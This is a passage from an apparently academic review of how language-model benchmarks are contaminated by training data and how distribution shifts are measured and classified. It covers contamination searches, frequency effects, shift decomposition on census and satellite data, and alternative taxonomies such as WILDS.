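| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer, in the benchmark's own format. The AIME row shows why a label can go out of date. The 2024 competition could not have been in text from 2022, but three of its 30 problems were in the 2025 crawl. A test that was absent from one model's training data can therefore appear in its successor's.

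The search is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded questions. It also covers pages that a commercial model's developer might have used, but nobody outside the company knows whether the developer trained on them or filtered them out.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A program found the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. The search covered all the data from the later training stages and 1% of the pretraining data.

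They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters, which look mainly for shared strings, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. The judge may also have flagged pairs that were not duplicates. It checked up to 500 candidates per problem, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about one false duplicate for a problem with 500 candidates. The researchers therefore had a second model recheck the flagged pairs.

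Their definition is also broad. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a standard task that any large collection of code is likely to include. Its inclusion may count as contamination, or it may just mean that the exercise is typical of what the model learned from.

### Measuring whether overlap helps

Finding a test item in the training data does not show that the model benefited from it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, a paper that Hupkes co-wrote, therefore judged measures of overlap by their relation to test scores. They calculated an estimated performance gain:

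gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items without flagged overlap

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a measure flags 400 of them. If a model gets 90% of the flagged items right and 60% of the others, its overall score is 72% and the estimated gain is 12 points.

Singh and colleagues compared four measures of overlap between benchmark items and training data on 13 benchmarks and seven models. The most useful measure is the length of the longest run of text that an item shares with the training data, as a fraction of the item's length. With it, they found a significant score gain from overlap in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for each of the other three measures. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On SiQA, the measures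 flagged up to about half of the items, but the overlap had no detectable effect on any model's score.

The HumanEval result seems to conflict with the table above, since Xu and colleagues found no dirty HumanEval items in the Pile, whereas Singh and colleagues found substantial contamination in the same corpus. The difference probably comes from their thresholds. Xu and colleagues required 80% of an item's strings to match, while Singh and colleagues' best threshold for HumanEval was a shared run covering only 10–12% of the item. A contamination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and threshold used.

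The estimated gain may be too large. Flagged items may be easier than the rest, in which case the model would have done better on them anyway. Singh and colleagues also chose the measure and threshold that showed the clearest effect for each benchmark, which tends to make effects look larger.

A controlled experiment avoids the first problem. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that about 10% of its translation test examples were already in the pretraining data. The researchers removed those examples from the test, trained a clean model, then added test material to the training data in controlled ways and compared the results. This gives much better evidence of cause and effect, but it requires repeated pretraining, which few teams can afford for a large model.

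### Relating accuracy to frequency

A model may also do better on familiar words or numbers without having seen the test question. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occur in the Pile and gave arithmetic questions to three models trained on it. They measured a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

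GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, got 35.9% of multiplication questions right when the prompt contained two worked examples. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on questions with common numbers than on those with rare ones, though even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training corpus. Once the prompt contained enough examples, there was almost no gap in converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

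These models are very old. The result is also a correlation, and common numbers could be easier to multiply because they are often small or round. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by changing the frequencies. They trained small models on web text mixed with artificial sentences and asked them questions such as which of two countries is larger.

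Early in training, the models chose the country they had seen more often. Later they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question, and they chose the correct one only after that. When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the training data, the early preference for frequent names nearly disappeared, so frequency was a cause of it. With natural frequencies, even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct country was the more common one.

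Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared for every task and model size. The shortcut could easily be missed in an average score, because large countries also tend to be mentioned more often (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

Frequency analysis suits the taxonomy well because a term's frequency can serve as τ, the taxonomy's symbol for the property that separates two sets of data. A researcher can test on terms below a chosen frequency, so the shift is known instead of assumed. But the researcher must choose which frequency to count. For facts that link two things, such as a country and its largest city, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of times both names occur together was a better predictor of how OLMo represents the fact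 (r = 0.82) than the frequency of either name alone (0.66 and 0.59). The method also requires open training data or a similar open corpus.

### Changing the test

When the training data are closed, researchers can still change the test. *CoreEval* (2025) describes a way to rebuild test sets automatically using recent real-world knowledge. The researchers checked the method by deliberately training eight open models on test material and comparing the effects on the original and updated test sets. They also tried to separate what a model gains by learning the form of a task from what it gains by seeing the test data. These experiments show how the updated tests perform after a known leak, but a commercial model may have had other kinds of exposure that only its developer knows about.

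Rewording old questions probably offers less protection. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on the original versions of those items, and by just as much on the half they left out. In a more realistic trial, they mixed four rewritten copies of each of 125 items into 10,000 training examples. The resulting model scored 11.4 points higher on the left-out items than a model trained without the copies, partly because the second model's score had fallen during training.

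The improvement did not extend to another set of mystery problems, so Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalisation". The evidence for "shallow" is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on that other set, where guessing gives about 24%, so the set may have been too hard to show any improvement. In a similar experiment with MBPP, though, rewritten items raised accuracy on a related test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

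Writing new questions is safer, because a question written after training ended can't be in the training data, although a close variant of it can. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) argues that even new test sets are highly likely to be contaminated, because developers are using up nearly all public text. This overstates the risk of exact copies. New questions may also be harder than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals. To compare the difficulty of the two versions, researchers need to give both to people or to a model with known training data.

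Hupkes and colleagues suggest learning from experiments on people, whose earlier experience researchers can't control either. Psychologists often solve this problem with invented words, as in the wug test, though such words are less certain to be new to a model than to a person.

### Checking whether answers agree

Another approach is to ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) define generalisation as consistent output when the wording of an input changes but its meaning doesn't. They measured variation in models' answers, confidence and internal activity for individual examples. No model was equally stable in every respect, and the ranking of models could reverse from one dataset to another.

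A model that gives different answers to two wordings of the same question must be wrong at least once if the question has only one correct answer. Suppose a team asks 1,000 such questions, each in two wordings, and the answers disagree for 180 of them. At least 180 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, so the model's accuracy can't be above 91%. The team can work this out without seeing the training data or knowing the correct answers.

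Consistent answers do not guarantee that a model has generalised. A model that answers "yes" to every sentence pair in HANS is perfectly consistent but right only half the time. A model may also answer two wordings of a question consistently because it saw both in training or uses the same shortcut for both.

The same problem arises across languages. A model that correctly names the president of Germany in English and Turkish may have learned the fact once and used it in both languages, or it may have learned it separately from English and Turkish web pages. Questions about facts that appear in only one language would be more informative, but it is hard to be sure that a fact doesn't appear in any of the others.

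Stability is therefore better treated as a requirement for generalisation than as a definition of it. The test also needs a baseline, because a language model's output is often partly random. To get one, a team can ask the identical question twice, then check whether rewording it causes more disagreement between answers than repeating it does.

### GenBench's 2024 task

In 2024, GenBench invited researchers to create tests with a known shift from large training corpora. Participants could choose from three public corpora (C4, RedPajama-Data-1T and Dolma) and three existing tests (MMLU, HumanEval and SiQA). They had to devise a way to measure how far a test is from a corpus, then produce a version of the test that is further away by that measure. Each new version needed at least 200 examples. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so participants who chose it had to add problems or write several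 versions of some.

This addresses the problem of assumed shifts well, because other researchers can check the distance themselves. But a greater distance does not necessarily make a better test. Misspelling every word in MMLU would move it further from ordinary web text, but the altered benchmark would mostly test whether a model can read misspelled words. So participants still had to explain why their kind of distance mattered.

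The task produced few full papers. The 2024 *GenBench* proceedings report two, but the table of contents does not separate them from the main track. Judging by their subjects, they are most likely *MMLU-SR*, a stress test of reasoning, and *SlayQA*, a test of social reasoning that uses neopronouns (newly coined gender-neutral pronouns). Neopronouns are rare in most text, so adding them would be a simple way to make questions about social situations differ more from the training data. None of the titles in the proceedings mentions HumanEval.

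The method can't measure the distance for a model whose training data is secret. A test that is far from Dolma is probably also fairly far from other collections of web text, but a developer may have added specialised data that is closer to the test.

### Models with more training stages

Hupkes and colleagues write that their taxonomy "can be naturally extended" beyond pretraining and finetuning to any number of learning stages. Olmo 3 is a useful test of this claim. After pretraining, its developers trained it to follow instructions, then on people's or models' preferences between answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own high-scoring answers more likely.

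The formulas are easy to extend. If θₖ stands for the model's parameters after stage k, Dₖ for the data and φₖ for the training settings, each stage can be written as:

p(θₖ | Dₖ, φₖ, θₖ₋₁)

Marking the shifts takes more work because four training stages and a test form ten pairs, compared with three pairs for three distributions, and each pair can have its own shift type. The later stages can't be ignored. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. A team that searched only the pretraining text could have missed them. The Olmo developers have since corrected the error.

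Some stages also fit the taxonomy's definitions better than others.

| Stage or addition | What the model receives | Fit with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Requests with good answers | Good: it is another set of inputs and outputs |
| Preference tuning | Requests with a better and a worse answer | Partial: the label is a choice between answers, but the test requires an answer |
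| Reinforcement learning | Requests, and scores for its own answers | Poor: the answers change as the model learns |
| Examples in the prompt | Worked examples during the test | No training stage to mark |
| Tools | Search results or program output during the test | No training stage to mark |

Reinforcement learning is difficult to classify because the model itself produces the outputs, so there is no fixed p(y|x) to compare with the test. Researchers can still compare the training requests with the test requests and check whether the scoring rule rewards the same thing as the test.

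Under the taxonomy, worked examples in a prompt have to count as part of the test input, even though they can change the results as much as a training stage might. In the experiment by Razeghi and colleagues, adding two examples raised GPT-J's multiplication accuracy from 5.4% to 35.9% and widened the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers from 18.0 to 77.6 points. The evaluation card has no row for the number of examples.

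Web search creates a different problem, because a model could find a benchmark's answers during the test even if they were never in its training data. Adding more learning stages to the taxonomy would not cover this, because searching doesn't change the model's parameters. The taxonomy would need a separate entry for material available during the test.

The claim therefore holds for stages that use fixed examples, but not for everything developers now do with a model. A practical extension would list each stage separately, with its shift from the test data and the evidence for that shift. Many entries for commercial models would still be "assumed", but readers could see which stages somebody had checked.

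### Are most uses close to i.i.d. anyway?

Hupkes and colleagues also mention a possible, more basic objection that complex forms of generalisation are unnecessary for models trained on enormous amounts of English, because most real uses are close to i.i.d. They don't take a position, but they ask researchers who believe this about their own experiments to say so and justify it.

The MBPP findings partly support the objection. If the training data contain an equivalent of every exercise in a programming test, they probably contain equivalents of many everyday programming requests too. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the similar view that developers can make models useful by including all common tasks in the training data.

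However, training data can cover a use without making it an i.i.d. test. Coverage only requires every input that can occur in use to have some probability of occurring in training, while i.i.d. requires each input to be as likely in training as in use. The arithmetic results show how much this difference can matter, since GPT-J did far worse on less common numbers even though it had seen every number millions of times. Chan and colleagues' work suggests that larger and more recent models go through a similar phase, though it doesn't show how much of the bias remains in today's leading systems.

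A good score on one extra test can't settle the matter either. Boglioni and colleagues found that results on one out-of-distribution test do not reliably carry over to another.

The objection is most convincing for routine requests in English. It is weaker for rare names, languages with little text online and events after training ended, and it can't apply to a problem that nobody has solved before. Models sometimes succeed on unfamiliar material too. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites evidence that language models can predict how numerical systems develop over time without being finetuned for the task.

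A company that gets mostly routine requests can test a model without knowing what its training data contained. It can draw a random sample of its users' requests and check the model's answers. The score estimates how well the model handles similar requests from the same users. It doesn't show whether the model would still perform well if the users or their requests changed.

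## What does the taxonomy leave out, and do other schemes fill the gaps?

None of the five axes records how big a change is, though this partly determines how well a model copes when its users or their requests change. Film reviews from next month and film reviews from 1950 could both count as a covariate shift from today's reviews. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between two distributions may substantially affect how hard the test is, and say that a future version of the taxonomy could take it into account. They also warn that measuring the distance is often problematic.

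### How large is the shift?

Researchers can instead measure how much a shift lowers a particular model's performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into a part due to the change in p(x) and a part due to the change in p(y|x).

Since a change in p(y|x) can only be measured on inputs that occur in both data sets, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution s(x), which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

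s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is how often an input occurs in the training data, q(x) is how often it occurs in the new data, and ∝ means "proportional to". To estimate the weights, they train a second classifier to guess which data set an input came from. Training examples count for more if they look like new data, and new examples count for more if they look like training data. They then go from the training data to the new data in three steps and record how much the error rises at each:

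1. Change the inputs from the training distribution to the shared one, keeping the training data's p(y|x).
2. Keep the shared inputs and change to the new data's p(y|x).
3. Change the inputs from the shared distribution to the new one.

Steps 1 and 3 measure how much error the change in p(x) adds, and step 2 measures how much the change in p(y|x) adds. Cai and colleagues tried this on US census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The figures are in percentage points of error, with standard errors of roughly one point or less.

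| Training data and new data | Step 1: p(x) | Step 2: p(y\|x) | Step 3: p(x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, with education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, then all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, then all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 |

Both age experiments are covariate shifts, but one reduced the model's accuracy more than twice as much as the other. They also had different remedies. For the model trained only on young people, the remedy was to add data about older people, which raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included too few older people, giving those few more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

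In the Maryland case, people with the same recorded details had different chances of being employed, partly because Marylanders tend to have more education. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy there from 61% to 70%.

The breakdown alone doesn't determine the remedy. In the third row, step 3 is still the largest part, and Cai and colleagues generally link a large step 3 to a need for new data. But they recommended reweighting because step 1 was larger than in the second row, and the result supported that recommendation.

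The method needs labelled examples from both data sets, so it can't be used on a commercial model whose training data is secret. It also needs some overlap between the inputs in the two sets, and COGS has none if the input is a whole sentence. Researchers could compare broader features instead, but the result would depend on which features they chose. The method only works for scores that are averages over examples, which rules out F1.

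A model may also handle a large shift without performing worse. Another of Cai and colleagues' experiments shows how much the diagnosis depends on the model. They used satellite images labelled by land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. They compared an ordinary network with one trained using DANN, a method that also uses unlabelled new images and is designed to make the network's internal representations of old and new images similar. This time they applied the three steps to those representations.

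| Network | Step 1: p(x) | Step 2: p(y\|x) | Step 3: p(x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

As intended, DANN removed most of the performance drop caused by the change in inputs. But images with similar representations now had different correct labels in the two periods, so the total drop was almost the same. The taxonomy would give both networks the same shift type, because it classifies the data and not the model. Researchers who want to report the drop caused by a shift should therefore report it with each model's score.

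A 2026 benchmark asks whether researchers can tell in advance which models a covariate shift will hurt least. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many versions of three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested them on corrupted or slightly altered photographs. From each of 26 groups of trained networks, they picked one using only information available before that test. They scored each choice by its regret:

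regret = (gap of the chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

The gap is a network's training accuracy minus its accuracy on the altered photographs. A regret of 0 means the best possible choice, and 1 means the worst. Picking the network whose error rose least when its parameters were slightly disturbed gave an average regret of 0.13. Picking by accuracy on unaltered photographs gave 0.18, and picking at random gave 0.39. The first two results have overlapping margins of error. Picking by loss on unaltered photographs gave 0.44, which is no better than chance.

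Some of the signals worked for one kind of network but not for others. For one kind, measures of whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap on corrupted photographs, but for the other two the correlation was below 0.1. The ranking of the selection methods also changed with the severity of the alterations, although Nakai and colleagues had few groups for that comparison. This change in ranking is some evidence that the size of a shift matters even when its type stays the same.

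However, a worse network can have a smaller gap. A network that scores 80% in training and 70% on altered photographs has a gap of 10 points, while one that scores 99% and 80% has a gap of 19 points but is more accurate on both. Nakai and colleagues did not test whether p(y|x) stayed the same. They call the shift "covariate" because of how the altered photographs were made, much as the GenBench annotators did with changes of domain.

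### Images, molecules and internal representations

The taxonomy's definitions don't depend on language, and the CIFAR-10 experiment fits them easily. Its motivation is practical, its generalisation type is robustness, its shift type is covariate, its shift source is a generated shift and its shift locus is train–test.

Hupkes and colleagues did not review studies that combine several kinds of data, because these involve more distributions, and therefore more shifts, than a single taxonomy could easily describe. They consider including such studies a compelling next step. For example, a system that answers questions about photographs could be tested on new photographs, new questions, or new pairings of familiar photographs and questions. All three tests change p(x) and could leave p(y|x) unchanged, so the label "covariate" would not distinguish them.

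*Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (Xiao, Takano and colleagues, 2026) defines its own axes of generalisation for a problem in biology. It tests models of biosynthetic gene clusters, which are groups of neighbouring genes that together let an organism make a molecule such as an antibiotic. In one task, the model is given a gene cluster and has to find its molecule in a pool of candidates. The researchers kept 20% of the gene cluster families for testing under a "genotype shift", and 20% of the molecules' basic ring structures for testing under a "phenotype shift".

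Splitting by gene family selects examples by their input, which is a covariate shift, while splitting by ring structure selects them by their output, which is a prior shift. The taxonomy has no separate value for prior shifts such as this one and the rise in toxic comments. The best method on this task, which counts the types of protein unit in a cluster, put the right molecule in its top ten 62% of the time on a random split, 55% on new ring structures and 50% on new gene families. The margins of error are 6 to 11 points, so the order of the last two is uncertain.

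Hupkes and colleagues also excluded studies of a model's internal representations. They see no reason in principle why the taxonomy couldn't cover such studies, although it might need a way to distinguish them from studies of behaviour. They suggest comparing the two kinds of study when they have the same values on all five axes. The satellite experiment shows why this could be useful. The two networks lost about the same amount of accuracy, but for different reasons, and the difference was visible only in their representations.

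### Can models with the same test loss behave differently?

A more fundamental objection to describing tests by their data is that the data don't determine how a model handles unfamiliar input. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that two language models with the same training data and the same test loss can behave differently outside that data.

Their argument starts from how test loss works. For a language model q and text with the true distribution p, the loss exceeds its minimum by

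D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible texts x, each weighted by how often it occurs. A text that never occurs adds nothing, so how the model handles it doesn't affect the loss.

Reizinger and colleagues showed this with a small Transformer trained on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no "a" comes after a "b". The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but the model can still satisfy the first by adding two b's. On eight-letter prompts of this kind, it did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers gave two other models extra training on either helpful or harmful examples. All three models reached the same test loss but satisfied the first rule at very different rates.

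The argument hardly changes if a prompt has a tiny chance of occurring rather than none, and real text is messy enough that almost any short prompt has some chance. Suppose one text in a million contains a certain kind of question, to which the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. A model that swaps these two numbers will always prefer the wrong answer, yet its loss rises by only about 0.00000008. Similarly, Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the training text, a model can come as close as you like to the true distribution and still lack the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

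The mathematics shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The model that did badly on the a's and b's had been trained on harmful examples. The researchers compared the 43.7% with an untrained network's score of zero, which is a weak baseline.

Ordinary training provides better evidence, such as the BERT models with similar MNLI scores but very different HANS scores. Reizinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which two models had the same pretraining loss but differed by 10% in accuracy after finetuning.

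Two experiments with the same values on all five axes can have different results because of the network's design, its initial parameters or the way it was trained. The taxonomy's formulas include the initial parameters and training settings, but no axis records them.

The data also don't determine the right answer to "abaa". The training strings obey both rules, so they give no reason to keep one when the other is broken. Reizinger and colleagues chose the counting rule themselves. Only the motivation and the generalisation type on an evaluation card give any hint of such a choice, and neither would specify the rule.

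### What other schemes record

WILDS, a collection of real-world data sets that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, distinguishes domain generalisation from subpopulation shift. In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains that are missing from the training data. In subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. The two age experiments with census data differ in this way, although the taxonomy gives them the same shift type.

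Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has another scheme. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kirk and colleagues describe each version of a task by its context, such as the weight of an object that a robot has to lift. As *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the researcher chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and the program gets no further training before the test.

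If the robot trains on weights from 1 to 5 kilograms, a test at 2.5 kilograms may be interpolation, while a test at 10 kilograms is extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an experiment can involve interpolation in one property and extrapolation in another. A context is much like τ, the taxonomy's symbol for the property that separates two data sets, but the evaluation card has no place for the values of τ. For SCAN's length test, a researcher could add "trained on up to 22 actions, tested on 24 to 48", which would show readers the direction and rough size of the shift.

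Kirk and colleagues also compare tests by context efficiency, or how many contexts the program may train on. The taxonomy has no equivalent, although the COGS experiments with more varied noun phrases showed how much the variety of training data can matter.

The satellite experiment can be classified under both schemes if each image counts as a task whose context is a year and a region.

| What changes | WILDS | Contexts | Hupkes and colleagues |
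|---|---|---|---|
| Year: before 2013, then 2016 onwards | Domain generalisation | Extrapolation | Covariate shift, across domains |
| Region: different proportions | Subpopulation shift | No new contexts | Covariate shift, across domains |

WILDS shows that the model has seen every region but none of the test years, so researchers should check accuracy for each region as well as the average. The contexts add that the test years all follow the training years, after a gap of about three years. The taxonomy merges the two changes, but it also records the motive, source and locus. The schemes are compatible, and a short note under the evaluation card could include what the other two add. None of them would have revealed that DANN had turned a problem with p(x) into one with p(y|x).

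*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation": forming a general idea from examples, the resulting idea, and applying that idea to new cases. A child who hears "dogs" and "cups" may form the rule "add -s" and apply it to "wug". The Hupkes et al. taxonomy mostly describes tests of the third.

Their scheme lets researchers ask what the model has learned, which could be a rule, a typical example or a store of remembered cases. A model could produce "wugs" by applying a rule or by comparing "wug" with "bug" and "mug", so the answer alone doesn't show which it learned. To find out, researchers would need to test words that resemble no familiar noun, or examine the model's internal representations.
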